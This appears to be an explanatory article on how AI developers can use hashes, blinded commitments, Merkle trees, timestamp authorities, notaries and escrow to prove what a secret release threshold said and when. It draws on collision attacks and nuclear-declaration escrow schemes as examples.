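# Timestamps, notaries and escrow for AI deployment commitments, safety cases and model weights

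## What a timestamp, a notary and an escrow agent each establish

An AI developer (a company that builds or deploys an AI model) can keep a document secret and later prove what it contained on a given date. The proof depends on a third party, which can be a service that signs the current time, a public register, a notary, or an agent who keeps the document under contract. Developers can use these arrangements for deployment commitments, which are promises about the conditions under which they will release, restrict or withdraw a model. They can also use them for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, and for files of model weights, the numbers set during training.

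Suppose a developer is about to test how well a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Before the test, its staff write down that the company will not release the model if it completes more than 20 per cent of the tasks. The company keeps this threshold secret, because it would tell an attacker how much help a released model may still give. The model completes 18 per cent of the tasks and the company releases it. Outsiders want to know whether the threshold was always 20 per cent or was raised, say from 15, after the result came in.

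California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a developer that redacts to describe the character and justification of the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not name an outside party to hold that information. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is a real deterrent, but an investigator who opened the developer's files four years later would still have to work out whether a redacted threshold in them was the original one.

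### Hashes, sealed commitments and signatures

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. According to *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns both the developer's one sentence and a file of several hundred gigabytes into 64 characters. Replacing 20 with 21 in the sentence produces a completely different hash, and NIST notes elsewhere in the glossary that changing a single bit is enough.

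The developer could give outsiders the hash of its sentence before the test and the sentence itself afterwards, and anyone could recompute the hash and compare. But a hash alone may not keep the sentence secret. *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment* (Halevi, 1997), a doctoral thesis at MIT, explained that a recipient who can list the possible messages can hash each of them and look for a match. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so a person who guessed the wording would have the secret figure in well under a second.

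The developer can fix this by hashing the message together with a blinding value, a long random secret that only the developer knows. Lecture notes from Stanford write this as H(m, r), where m is the message and r the random value, and explain that H(m) alone is not a commitment because m may be too easy to guess. With 256 random bits in r, the number of candidates grows from 101 to 101 × 2^256, too many for any computer to try.

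Cryptographers call the value H(m, r) a commitment, but "sealed commitment" is a safer name here because a deployment commitment is a promise. Halevi compares it to a locked box that the sender hands over now and whose key the sender hands over later. The commitment is hiding if the recipient learns nothing about the message from it, so nobody who has H(m, r) can tell a threshold of 20 from one of 15. It is binding if the sender cannot make it match a different message, so a developer that sealed 20 cannot find a blinding value that makes 25 fit. The developer hands over the key, or opens the commitment, by revealing m and r, and anyone can then repeat the calculation.

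Halevi proves that no sealed commitment can be both absolutely hiding and absolutely binding. If only one message fits the commitment, a recipient with unlimited computing power can find it by trying every message and every blinding value. If several messages fit, a sender with unlimited computing power can find a second one and switch to it. Every real scheme therefore relies on some calculation being too hard for one of them, and Halevi suggests asking whether the sender's or the recipient's protection has to last longer. A developer that reveals its threshold after a month needs the binding to hold for a month. If it never reveals the threshold, the hiding has to hold for as long as disclosure would be dangerous.

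A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. If the developer's head of safety signs the file containing the threshold, a reader can confirm that the owner of that key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The definitions in NIST's *digital signature* include origin, integrity and non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot later deny having signed. One of them expressly excludes confidentiality, since a signature does not hide the file's contents. A signature also does not establish a date, because the head of safety can sign the file in June and type "1 March" at the top. The mathematics behind signatures can weaken too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet,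 without naming the algorithms.

### Six claims about one record

A developer that produces a dated record usually wants its audience to believe several claims. It helps to consider them separately, because good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

A timestamp most directly supports the claim that a record existed by a certain date. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes two ways to prove a document's age. To prove that a document is at least as old as a given moment, its author must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper. To prove that it is no older than a given moment, the author must include something that nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that morning's share prices. An ordinary timestamp provides only the first kind of proof, so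 *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) treats a stamp in general as evidence only that nobody back-dated the document.

This limit could decide the dispute about the developer's secret threshold. A timestamp of 1 March proves that the sentence existed by then, but not that the test came later. Staff could have quietly run the test in February, seen the model score 18 per cent, and written "20 per cent" in March, and the timestamp would still be valid.

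The claim that the record is unchanged is simpler to check. Recomputing the hash shows whether the copy the developer produces later is byte-for-byte identical to the one originally recorded. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, described a check that a document existed "in exactly its current form" at the stated time. Such a strict check can also hurt an honest party, because a file that someone has opened and re-saved in a newer word processor will usually fail it even if every word is the same.

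A timestamp does not show who made a record, because a hash contains no name, so a thief can timestamp a stolen document. The internet standard for timestamps, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001), forbids the timestamp authority to identify the requester in what it signs. A developer that wants its name on the record has to sign the record first and then timestamp the signed version.

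A timestamp does not show that a record is true. A developer can timestamp the sentence "we tested the model for 400 hours" after testing it for four.

A threshold is a decision, so there is little in it to be false, but it may not be the only one the developer sealed. A developer could seal 101 sentences, each giving a different whole-percentage threshold from 0 to 100, get a timestamp on every one, run the test, and then open whichever sentence suits the score. That sentence would pass verification. The standard from Adams and colleagues lets the timestamping authority check that a hash has the right length but forbids it from examining the hash in any other way, so the authority could not detect the scheme. Haber and Stornetta suggested a practice that helps a little. A company hashes every document it creates in a day, enters the hashes in a log, and timestamps the log. An auditor who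 later sees the whole log can tell whether any document is missing, and would find the other 100 thresholds there, provided that staff had entered them.

The last claim is that the developer acted in line with the record. A company can seal a promise not to release any model that scores above 20 per cent, then release one that scored 30. Checking whether it kept the promise requires other evidence, such as the test results and the identity of the model it released.

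### Four kinds of holder

A holder is the third party that keeps the hash, the dated record or the sealed document. There are four main kinds. A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time and returns the signed statement, called a timestamp token. A transparency log is a public, append-only list whose readers can detect whether the operator has removed or altered an entry. Each submitter gets a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is in the list. A notary is an official authorised by the state to witness signatures and certify documents, with powers that vary a good deal between countries. An escrow agent keeps a deposit under contract and releases it when the stated conditions are met.

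| Claim | Timestamp authority | Transparency log | Notary | Escrow agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record existed by a date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the day of deposit |
| It is unchanged | Yes, if the hash matches | Yes, if the hash matches | If the notary keeps a copy or certifies the hash | Yes, while the deposit stays intact |
| A named party made it | No | Only if the log checks who submits | Shows who signed it | Shows who deposited it |
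| It is true | No | No | No | No |
| It is the only such record | No | Partly, among entries in the same log | No | No |
| The developer acted on it | No | No | No | No |

A person who signs a threshold in front of a notary has adopted it but may not have written it, and a person who deposits a file may not have made it. A sworn statement taken by a notary gives outsiders slightly more assurance of truth than the table shows, because a person who swears falsely can face prosecution, though the notary does not check the facts. The table lists only partial evidence of uniqueness, but that evidence is useful. If a developer promises in advance to enter all its thresholds in one log under its own name, anyone can count them, and 101 entries on the same day would be hard to explain. But the log would not include a record that the developer filed elsewhere.

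### Why the developer should not be its own holder

The table assumes a holder that is honest and separate from the developer, but the technology does not require this. Adams and colleagues mention that an organisation may want a timestamp authority for internal use, and a token from an in-house authority passes the same cryptographic checks as any other. It gives an outsider about as much assurance as the developer's word, because the developer controls both the clock and the signing key.

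The dates that ordinary software displays are weaker still. Git, which most software teams use to track versions of their files, attaches an author date and a committer date to each saved version, and users can set both. Git's *Date Formats* documentation lists the accepted formats. 30 seconds of code's *Create a commit with a different date*, a short tutorial, sets both dates to an evening in May 2020 and labels the saved version "Commit from the past". Git dates therefore don't prove when a developer wrote a threshold, because the developer could have typed them in.

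The English High Court case COPA v Wright shows why such dates may be unreliable. Craig Wright claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and relied on documents to prove it. An industry group, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), asked the court to declare that he was not. According to the judgment's section *Developments in the expert evidence*, the forensic experts issued a joint statement on 47 of the documents and concluded that 32 either had manipulated date metadata or were unreliable on other grounds. Wortley (2024), a lawyer at the firm that acted for the winning side, reported in *COPA v Wright* that the judge found forgery "on a grand scale". The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) fill a separate 150-page appendix.

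The court did catch the forgeries, so a party's own dates can be tested. But that took a six-week trial and forensic experts with access to the files, and people who doubt the date on an AI developer's threshold will rarely have either. This also hurts honest developers, because readers can't tell a true date from a false one by looking at it on a screen.

### Sealed envelopes and the first digital timestamps

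Scholars and inventors were dating and depositing paper records long before computers. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed packets since the eighteenth century, which let scientists secure priority for a discovery without publishing it. France's patent office later offered inventors the Soleau envelope, which it dated before keeping one half. Haber and Stornetta, researchers at the telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, began their 1991 paper with a laboratory notebook whose sewn-in pages a notary stamps at intervals, and a letter that someone mails to themselves and leaves unopened. They argued that the paper methods assume that tampering leaves traces and that some trusted party sees the record. The first assumption fails for digital files, which anyone can edit without leaving a mark on the disk.

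They started with what they called a digital safety-deposit box, a service that keeps a copy of each client's document and records the date it arrived. They found four problems with it. The service can read the document, long documents take too much bandwidth and storage, the service may lose or corrupt its copy, and it may collude with a client to give a false date. Sending only a hash of the document solves the first two. If the service also adds the time, signs it together with the hash and returns the result, the client can check it at once and the service doesn't need to store anything, which solves the third.

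Collusion was harder to prevent, and they offered two schemes against it. In the first, each certificate includes data from the one before, so to back-date a document the service would have to fit it into a chain whose certificates other clients already hold. The second has no central service. The document's hash selects k other users at random, and all of them must sign the time. If half the users are corrupt and k is 40, a forger would have to try about 2^40 hashes, roughly a trillion, to find one that selects only accomplices.

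Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that a forger could get around the chain by preparing a false one long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later demonstrated a collusion attack on their work, so their claim that false dates were infeasible even with the service's collusion was too strong. Publicity makes a false chain much harder to pass off. Bayer and colleagues proposed combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single value stood for all of them. That value would be printed daily in a newspaper that libraries would keep on microfilm. With a million documents in a day, each owner would need to keep only 20 other hashes to prove that theirs was among them. Transparency logs use the same tree of hashes today.

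## Writing the record and sealing it with a hash

A developer can't correct a record after sealing it, because any change to the file changes the hash. The developer therefore has to settle the wording and the exact file that holds it before computing the hash.

### What to put in the record

In the earlier example, the staff wrote that the company would not release the model if it completed more than 20 per cent of the tasks, but they didn't define a completed task. Suppose the testers let the model try each task ten times. It completes 18 per cent of the tasks on a typical attempt, but 31 per cent if a task counts as completed when any of the ten attempts succeeds. The company could release the model under the first method of counting but not the second, and a matching hash can't show which one the staff meant.

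Other words in the sentence are just as loose. "The model" could mean the version before or after safety training, and the two may score very differently because safety training teaches a model to refuse such tasks. "Release" could mean access for the public, for a few business customers or for the company's own staff. A record that a stranger could apply would look more like this:

| Item | Example entry | Argument it heads off |
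|---|---|---|
| Subject | Release threshold for help with biological weapons, model A | Whether the promise covered this model and this hazard |
| Author | The head of safety, by name, for the company | Whether the company had adopted it or one employee had drafted it |
| Version | 1.0, replacing no earlier version | Whether some other draft was the real one |
| Date | 1 March 2027 | When the staff claim to have written it |
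| Compliance | No release if the model completes more than 200 of the 1,000 tasks in test set 3. A task counts if any of ten attempts succeeds. Testers use the version without safety training. | How to count, and on which version |
| Meaning of "release" | Access for anyone outside the company | Whether a trial with selected customers broke the promise |
| Opening | Within 30 days of the release decision, whatever the decision | Whether the company may postpone the opening forever |

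The date is only the developer's own claim, but it is worth including because a reader who finds a record dated 1 March with a timestamp of 20 April will want to know what happened in between. A hash computed from the list of the model's files is a safer way to identify the model than a product name, since companies reuse and change names.

Some commitments are deliberately vague. A company that seals "we will not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk" gets a valid hash for a promise that no test result could break, and the hash makes the promise look firmer than it is. The company can easily check its wording by giving the draft and ten invented test results to two people who did not write it, and asking each of them which results allow a release. If their answers differ, the wording isn't ready to seal.

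### Fixing the bytes

The same words saved as a Word document, a PDF and a text file produce three unrelated hashes. Even two text files that look identical on screen can differ. Windows programs traditionally end each line with two bytes and Linux programs with one, and a computer can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Exporting a document to PDF twice often gives two different files, because the software writes the export time into each. The developer should therefore publish the exact file it hashed, not a new export.

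Plain text is the best format for most records. It has no hidden fields, and programs will still open it in thirty years.

A fingerprint loose enough to ignore a re-saved file would be a poor way to record a promise, because it might also ignore a change from 200 tasks to 250. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes strict and tolerant methods in C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed information about origin to images and other files. C2PA ties the information to the file with a hash, a "hard binding" that fails as soon as someone edits the picture or changes its format. It also allows "soft bindings", such as invisible watermarks, which survive those changes.

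The developer is better off keeping the exact match and looking after the original. It can store several read-only copies and recompute the hash now and then to catch damage early. If only a re-saved copy of a text file survives, the original may still be recoverable. Anyone can try reversing the likely conversions, such as changed line endings, and a result that matches the old hash is the original.

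### Adding the blinding value

The developer now draws r, a blinding value of 32 random bytes (256 bits), and computes

c = H(r || m)

where m is the record, H is the hash function and || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. It gives out c and keeps r and m until the opening. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on privacy for transport data, sets out the reader's check as a function that returns 1 if the recomputed hash equals c and 0 if it does not.

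Without r, even this fuller record would be easy to guess. Suppose the company has opened an earlier record, so outsiders know the template and only the threshold and the date are new. The threshold can be any whole number of tasks from 0 to 1,000, and the date can be any of 365 days, which makes 1,001 × 365 = 365,365 candidate records. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second, which is slow by current standards, can hash them all in 0.37 seconds. The candidate whose hash matches the company's reveals the threshold and the date.

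With r in front, the attacker has to try every possible r with every candidate. There are 2^256 values of r, or about 10^77, which makes about 4 × 10^82 combinations. At a million combinations a second, the search would take around 10^69 years, and a computer a billion times faster would still need about 10^60.

The protection depends on r being long and random. If the developer used a four-digit PIN as r, an attacker could try all 3.65 billion combinations in about an hour. Making the hash function deliberately slow is no substitute for a long, random r. If each hash took a full minute, the 365,365 candidates would take about eight months on one processor core, but only six hours on a thousand cores. The developer also needs a fresh r for every record, because opening one record publishes its r and removes the protection from any other record that uses the same value.

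The boundary between r and m must also be fixed in advance. Suppose the record begins "No release above 200 tasks", and nobody has specified how long r is. The developer could later claim that the characters "No " were the end of r and that the record begins "release above 200 tasks". The joined bytes are the same, so the hash matches. Stating in advance that r is exactly 32 bytes prevents this. *A Sealed-bid Auction with Fund Binding* (2022) puts the random value last, which works equally well because the address, the bid and the random value are each exactly 256 bits long. Staff should also specify whether they hashed r as 32 raw bytes or as 64 hexadecimal characters, since the two give different hashes.

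The fact that collisions are hard to find doesn't by itself prove that c hides the record. Attaching the last bit of the input to a good hash function's output would leave collisions as hard to find as before, yet every hash would reveal one bit of the record. The Stanford lecture notes get around this by treating H as a truly random function, an assumption they describe as controversial. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* gives a somewhat more elaborate scheme that needs no such assumption and protects the message even against a recipient with unlimited computing power. H(r || m) with a standard hash function is enough for a threshold that stays secret for a few months, but a developer that needs secrecy for decades has a reason to consider the more elaborate scheme.

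### Collisions and the developer who cheats

NIST's overview page *Hash Functions* lists three properties an approved hash function should have and gives the strength of each in bits. A strength of n bits means an attacker needs about 2^n attempts.

| Property | What an attacker can't feasibly do | Strength of SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Find an input that produces a given hash | 256 bits |
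| Second-preimage resistance | Find another input with the same hash as a given input | 256 bits, a little less for long files |
| Collision resistance | Find any two inputs with the same hash | 128 bits |

Preimage resistance stops an outsider from working backwards from c. Second-preimage resistance stops someone from passing off a different document under a hash that another person has already fixed. For SHA-256, second-preimage resistance falls slightly as the file gets longer, but it is still about 223 bits for a 500-gigabyte file.

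The person most likely to cheat on a sealed promise is the one who made it, and that person can choose both inputs to the hash. Before publishing anything, a dishonest developer can write two versions, one with a threshold of 200 tasks and one with 300, and adjust harmless details in each in search of a pair with the same hash. Whether a commitment binds a dishonest developer therefore depends on collision resistance, the weakest of the three properties.

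Collisions are easier to find because the attacker can compare every hash with every other. After 2^128 attempts there are about 2^255 pairs, each with a one in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match is quite likely. But at 10^15 hashes a second, that many attempts would take about 10^16 years. The danger comes from flaws in a hash function that let an attacker find a collision in far fewer attempts.

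### Twelve winners of one election

MD5, once among the most widely used hash functions, has such flaws. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, showed how a cheat could exploit them. On 30 November 2007 they announced that a Sony PlayStation 3 had predicted the result of the next year's election. They published the MD5 hash of the prediction and promised to reveal the document after the vote.

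They had prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner, and all twelve had the published hash. They showed ten of them on the same web page, including files for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and kept two hidden as a challenge to readers. After the election they could have published the file that named the winner and thrown the others away.

MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates a short internal state after each one. If two files reach the same state and are identical from then on, they have the same hash. In 2006 the team had found how to take two files with completely different beginnings and calculate a stretch of random-looking data for each that brings both to the same state. They call this a chosen-prefix collision. To extend this to many files, they followed a method that John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno had described, called the Nostradamus attack. Eight files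 form four pairs, and each pair takes one collision to reach a shared state. Two more collisions merge the four states into two, and one more merges those, for a total of seven. The team began with eight candidates and added four after the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced. The additions took four more collisions, bringing the total to eleven. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC, so a single set of equipment could have done the whole job in about three weeks.

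They hid the random-looking data in image objects that a PDF viewer doesn't display. Each file contained only one candidate's name, even in its raw bits, so someone who examined the revealed file could not have told that eleven other files had the same hash. In an earlier demonstration by Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks, two PostScript files each contained both texts but displayed only one, so a close look at either file would have exposed the trick.

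When someone on a cryptography mailing list objected that this was a weakness of PDF and not of MD5, de Weger replied that the team could just as easily have put the data in visible images or Word documents, and had already made similar collisions in Windows programs and in the certificates that identify websites. He seems right that the weakness is in MD5, but the format still matters. A short plain-text record has nowhere to hide a few hundred bytes of gibberish, which is another reason to prefer it.

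A blinding value r would not have prevented this, because the cheater chooses it. A digital signature would not have helped either, because Stevens and colleagues signed the hash of one file and the signature was valid for all twelve. A timestamp on the hash would also have applied to all twelve. The trick leaves less evidence than sealing 101 thresholds separately, because the twelve predictions shared one hash and an auditor would have found only that one.

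### Which hash function to trust

Stevens and colleagues advised everyone to stop using MD5 for documents and predicted that SHA-1, a related but stronger hash function, would probably fail eventually. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures after 2013. In 2017 a team led by Stevens confirmed the prediction by publishing two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

SHA-256 is much more secure. It scrambles each block of input in 64 steps, and researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported a colliding pair found in 1.2 hours with 64 parallel threads, the first practical advance since 2013. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, reduced the work for a 36-step attack to 2^58.1 operations, which is within reach of a well-funded group. Their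 38-step attack needs 2^104.3 operations, far too many to carry out, and their method did not work on 39 steps of SHA-256. The 26 steps beyond 38 are a comfortable margin, though the record has moved several steps in a short time.

An AI developer could now be the first to discover a flaw in the hash function that seals its own commitments, and the people relying on those commitments should want some protection against that. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they were withholding the methods. They did not mention hash functions, and they said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards builds signatures entirely from hash functions, which is mildly reassuring, although its designers took care not to rely on collision resistance.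 There is no sign that any developer can break SHA-256.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten suggested a way for states that distrust each other to agree on a hash function. Each side proposes a function it trusts, and the two are combined so that the result is secure if either function is. The crudest way to do this is to publish two hashes of the same random value r and record m, one from SHA-256 and one from SHA3-256, which has a different design. To cheat, someone would need to find two different files that have the same SHA-256 hash and also the same SHA3-256 hash. But publishing two hashes gives an outsider two chances to learn something about the record, so Philippe and colleagues refer to more careful combinations that also preserve secrecy.

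A collision attack does less damage if it is discovered after the record is sealed. If researchers learn to make SHA-256 collisions in 2030, a developer that sealed its threshold in 2027 still can't replace it, because it would need a second file that matches the existing hash. As Philippe and colleagues noted, new collision attacks threaten old declarations only if they also make second preimages feasible.

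### Sealing many records under one hash

A developer may have thresholds for several hazards and want to open them at different times. It can't do that if it seals them all in one file, and sealing each one separately means lodging a hash for each with a holder. With a Merkle tree, the tree of hashes mentioned earlier, it can lodge one hash and still open the records one at a time.

Suppose a developer has eight records, m1 to m8, each with its own blinding value. It computes a sealed commitment for each record, h1 to h8. It hashes these in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78, hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, and hashes the last two together to get the root. The developer gives only the root to the holder.

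Suppose record 6 is the threshold for cyberattacks and the developer wants to open it alone. It reveals r6 and m6 together with three hashes from the tree: h5, h78 and h1234. The reader calculates

h6 = H(r6 || m6)

h56 = H(h5 || h6)

h5678 = H(h56 || h78)

root = H(h1234 || h5678)

and compares the last value with the root that the holder received. If they match, record 6 was in the tree from the start. The reader has learned nothing about the other seven records except that something fills their places.

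Each time the number of records doubles, the proof grows by one hash. A tree with 1,000 records needs ten levels, since 2^10 is 1,024, so a proof is ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes. The developer could instead publish a plain list of all 1,000 commitments, which would take 32,000 bytes and reveal no more about their contents. The tree's advantage is that the holder needs to keep only the 32-byte root.

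Every record here needs its own blinding value, because opening record 6 reveals h5. If h5 were a hash of record 5 without a blinding value, the reader could guess that record's threshold in under half a second.

A developer could still put five different thresholds for cyberattacks in five places in the tree and reveal whichever one suits it. To prevent that, each subject needs its own fixed place.

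### Sealed declarations of nuclear weapons sites

Arms control has a similar problem, with higher stakes. The United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites and stocks before the country gives up its weapons. North Korea fears that the list would guide a preventive attack if the talks collapsed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored sealed declarations of warheads as a way to get reluctant states to commit early. Their later proposal with Felten developed this idea in detail for North Korea. The country would seal the full list at the start, as one line of characters that its diplomats could bring to the first meeting on a piece of paper, and open it site by site as the talks progressed.

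Philippe and colleagues gave every location a fixed place in the tree. They laid a grid over the country with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, roughly a mile, which makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. A point's coordinates, written as an 18-digit binary number, determine the route from the root of the tree to its leaf. The leaf holds a sealed commitment either to a description of the site or to the statement that no site is there. Only 100 to 200 points would contain a site, but a commitment for an empty point looks exactly like one for a missile base. Opening a leaf takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

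Each description has an outer layer that gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner layer, which contains the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal that a storage site exists and keep the warhead count sealed until just before the inspectors arrive. The outer layer also includes two random numbers. The host supplies one as a blinding value. The inspectors supply the other, which proves that the host made the commitment after they supplied it, so the host can't present an old declaration as a current one.

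A challenge procedure makes omissions risky. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that leaf. If the leaf contains a site, an inspection follows later. If it contains "nothing here", a special inspection takes place, and finding a hidden facility would show that the declaration was false from the beginning. The inspected side can still influence the process to some extent. Philippe and colleagues observed that random selection of sites would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to choose the order and start with sites that are already known. Successful inspections at those sites would provide little evidence about the rest.

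An AI developer could use the same fixed places by assigning one leaf to each combination of model and hazard, and sealing "no threshold set" in the leaves it has not filled. If a regulator then asked for the leaf for model A and cyberattacks, the developer could give only one answer. The developer could also use the layers to reveal early which model and test a threshold covers, while keeping the number sealed. The comparison fails for inspection, because satellites can spot a missile base that its owner left out of the declaration, but a regulator has no such view of the tests that a company runs on its own computers.

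Researchers have continued to develop sealed declarations for arms control. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could limit its deployed missiles without a treaty partner. The state would seal a declaration, let a public source of random numbers pick silos, and show satellites that those silos are empty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that combines sealed commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could use it to show that it is complying with a treaty limit while keeping its sensitive warhead data sealed.

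A developer that never wants to publish its threshold could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the threshold in its sealed record is higher than the model's score, without revealing either number. The proof would be only as reliable as the score used in it. Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for such proofs in 2025, so the developer would have to persuade its audience to trust an unfamiliar method.

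### Losing the means to open

If the developer keeps the record but loses the blinding value r, it can't open the sealed commitment without searching the same 2^256 possibilities that were meant to stop outsiders. It can recover from a small loss. If 8 of r's 64 characters are illegible, there are about 4.3 billion ways to fill them in, and trying them all takes 72 minutes at a million hashes a second. Each further missing character multiplies the time by 16, so with 16 missing the search takes over half a million years.

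Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has really lost its blinding value or is lying to avoid opening the record. A company that sealed a threshold of 150 tasks and then released a model that completed 180 would have a strong incentive to lie. The developer should therefore state at the outset that failing to open the record by the deadline counts as breaking the promise. This rule is harsh on an honest company that really has lost its files, but without it any company could escape a bad result by claiming to have lost them.

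The obvious precaution is to make copies, and the simplest way is to write r as the first line of the record, so that there is only one file to preserve. But each copy could leak. Even leaking r alone is dangerous, because a thief who has r and c is back to guessing among 365,365 candidates. The company can reduce the risks of both loss and theft by splitting r mathematically into five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. It can then still recover r after losing two shares, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about r.

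Larger trees make the random numbers harder to store. North Korea would need a separate one for each of its 151,200 grid points, including the empty ones. It could generate them all from a single master secret, but losing that secret would leave the entire declaration permanently sealed.

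## Getting a signed time from a timestamp authority

The developer has c, the hash of its blinding value and record, and wants proof that c existed on 1 March 2027. It sends c to a timestamp authority and gets back a signed token. The exchange takes about a second, and some authorities charge nothing. RFC 3161, the standard by Adams and colleagues, sets out what each side sends and checks.

### The request

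The request contains the hash and the name of the hash function, here SHA-256. The developer can also include a request nonce, a large random number that the authority must copy into its reply. The nonce is separate from the blinding value, which never leaves the developer. Another optional field names the policy, or set of operating rules, that the developer wants the authority to follow. The developer can use a yes-or-no field to request the authority's certificate, the file that ties its public key to its name. The developer should choose yes, because a reader may need the certificate years after the authority has shut down.

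The authority checks that it recognises the hash function, that the function is not known to be weak, and that the hash has the right length (32 bytes for SHA-256). It should refuse a hash from a weak function. If the hash passes these checks, the authority signs without knowing what the record says.

The authority may need to know who its customers are, at least for billing. It can identify them when they connect, without naming them in the token.

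If the developer attaches its name by signing before it requests the token, it should sign c rather than the bare record. Otherwise, anyone with the developer's public key could check guessed records against the signature and would soon find the threshold.

### The token

| Field | Example | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and hash function | c, SHA-256 | Which record the token covers |
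| Serial number | 48213907 | Which of the authority's tokens this is |
| Time | 20270301141507Z | 14:15:07 on 1 March 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) |
| Accuracy | 1 second | The true time was between 14:15:06 and 14:15:08 |
| Ordering | No | The times alone may not show which of two tokens came first |
| Policy | An identifier | Which rules the authority followed |
| Request nonce | Copied from the request | The token answers this request and no other |
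| Signature | Made with a key used only for timestamps | Which authority issued the token |

The developer has to check the token as soon as it arrives. It verifies the signature, confirms that the authority's certificate is genuine and still valid, and checks that the hash and hash function match the ones it sent and that the timestamp policy is acceptable. If the hash is wrong, the developer can request another token within seconds, but if nobody notices until the record is opened two years later, a new token can't prove the original date.

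It must also check that the token is fresh, using either a clock it trusts or the nonce. If the developer stamps the same hash in March and again in June, an attacker on the network could answer the June request with a copy of the March token, which has a genuine signature and the right hash. The copy would contain the March nonce, which would not match the one in the June request.

### Which of two tokens came first

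Suppose staff get a token for the threshold marked 12:00:00.0, and an automated system gets one for the first file of test results marked 12:00:01.5. Each token is accurate to within one second, so the authority could have made the threshold's token between 11:59:59.0 and 12:00:01.0, and the results' token between 12:00:00.5 and 12:00:02.5. These ranges overlap, so the authority may have stamped the results first, for example at 12:00:00.6, and the threshold at 12:00:00.9.

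Under RFC 3161, a reader can put two tokens in order only if the gap between their times is greater than the sum of their accuracies. Here the gap is 1.5 seconds and the sum is 2 seconds, so the order is unknown.

If an authority sets the ordering field to yes, its tokens always sort correctly by time, however close together they are. This doesn't help order tokens from two different authorities. The easy solution is to wait an hour between stamping the threshold and starting the test.

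### What a court makes of a token

The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, distinguishes ordinary timestamps from qualified ones. A court may not reject an ordinary timestamp solely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the party relying on it must persuade the court that its date is right. Courts must presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the timestamped data is intact, so anyone who disputes the date must disprove it. Every member state must recognise a qualified timestamp issued in any other.

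To issue qualified timestamps, a provider must use an accurate clock linked to UTC, be audited at least every 24 months, and appear on a national list of trusted providers. If its failure to follow the rules harms someone, the law presumes that it acted negligently or intentionally unless it proves otherwise. If the provider isn't qualified, the person harmed has to prove negligence or intent.

The presumption applies only to the hash that the authority dated, so the developer still has to produce the matching record and blinding value. It doesn't cover who wrote the record or whether its contents are true. It also doesn't cover a token from an American authority unless the EU has recognised that service through a legal act or an agreement.

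*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) requires qualified timestamp tokens to include a standard statement, so readers can check whether an authority calls its token qualified. They should then look the provider up on the trusted list, since anyone can put the statement in a file.

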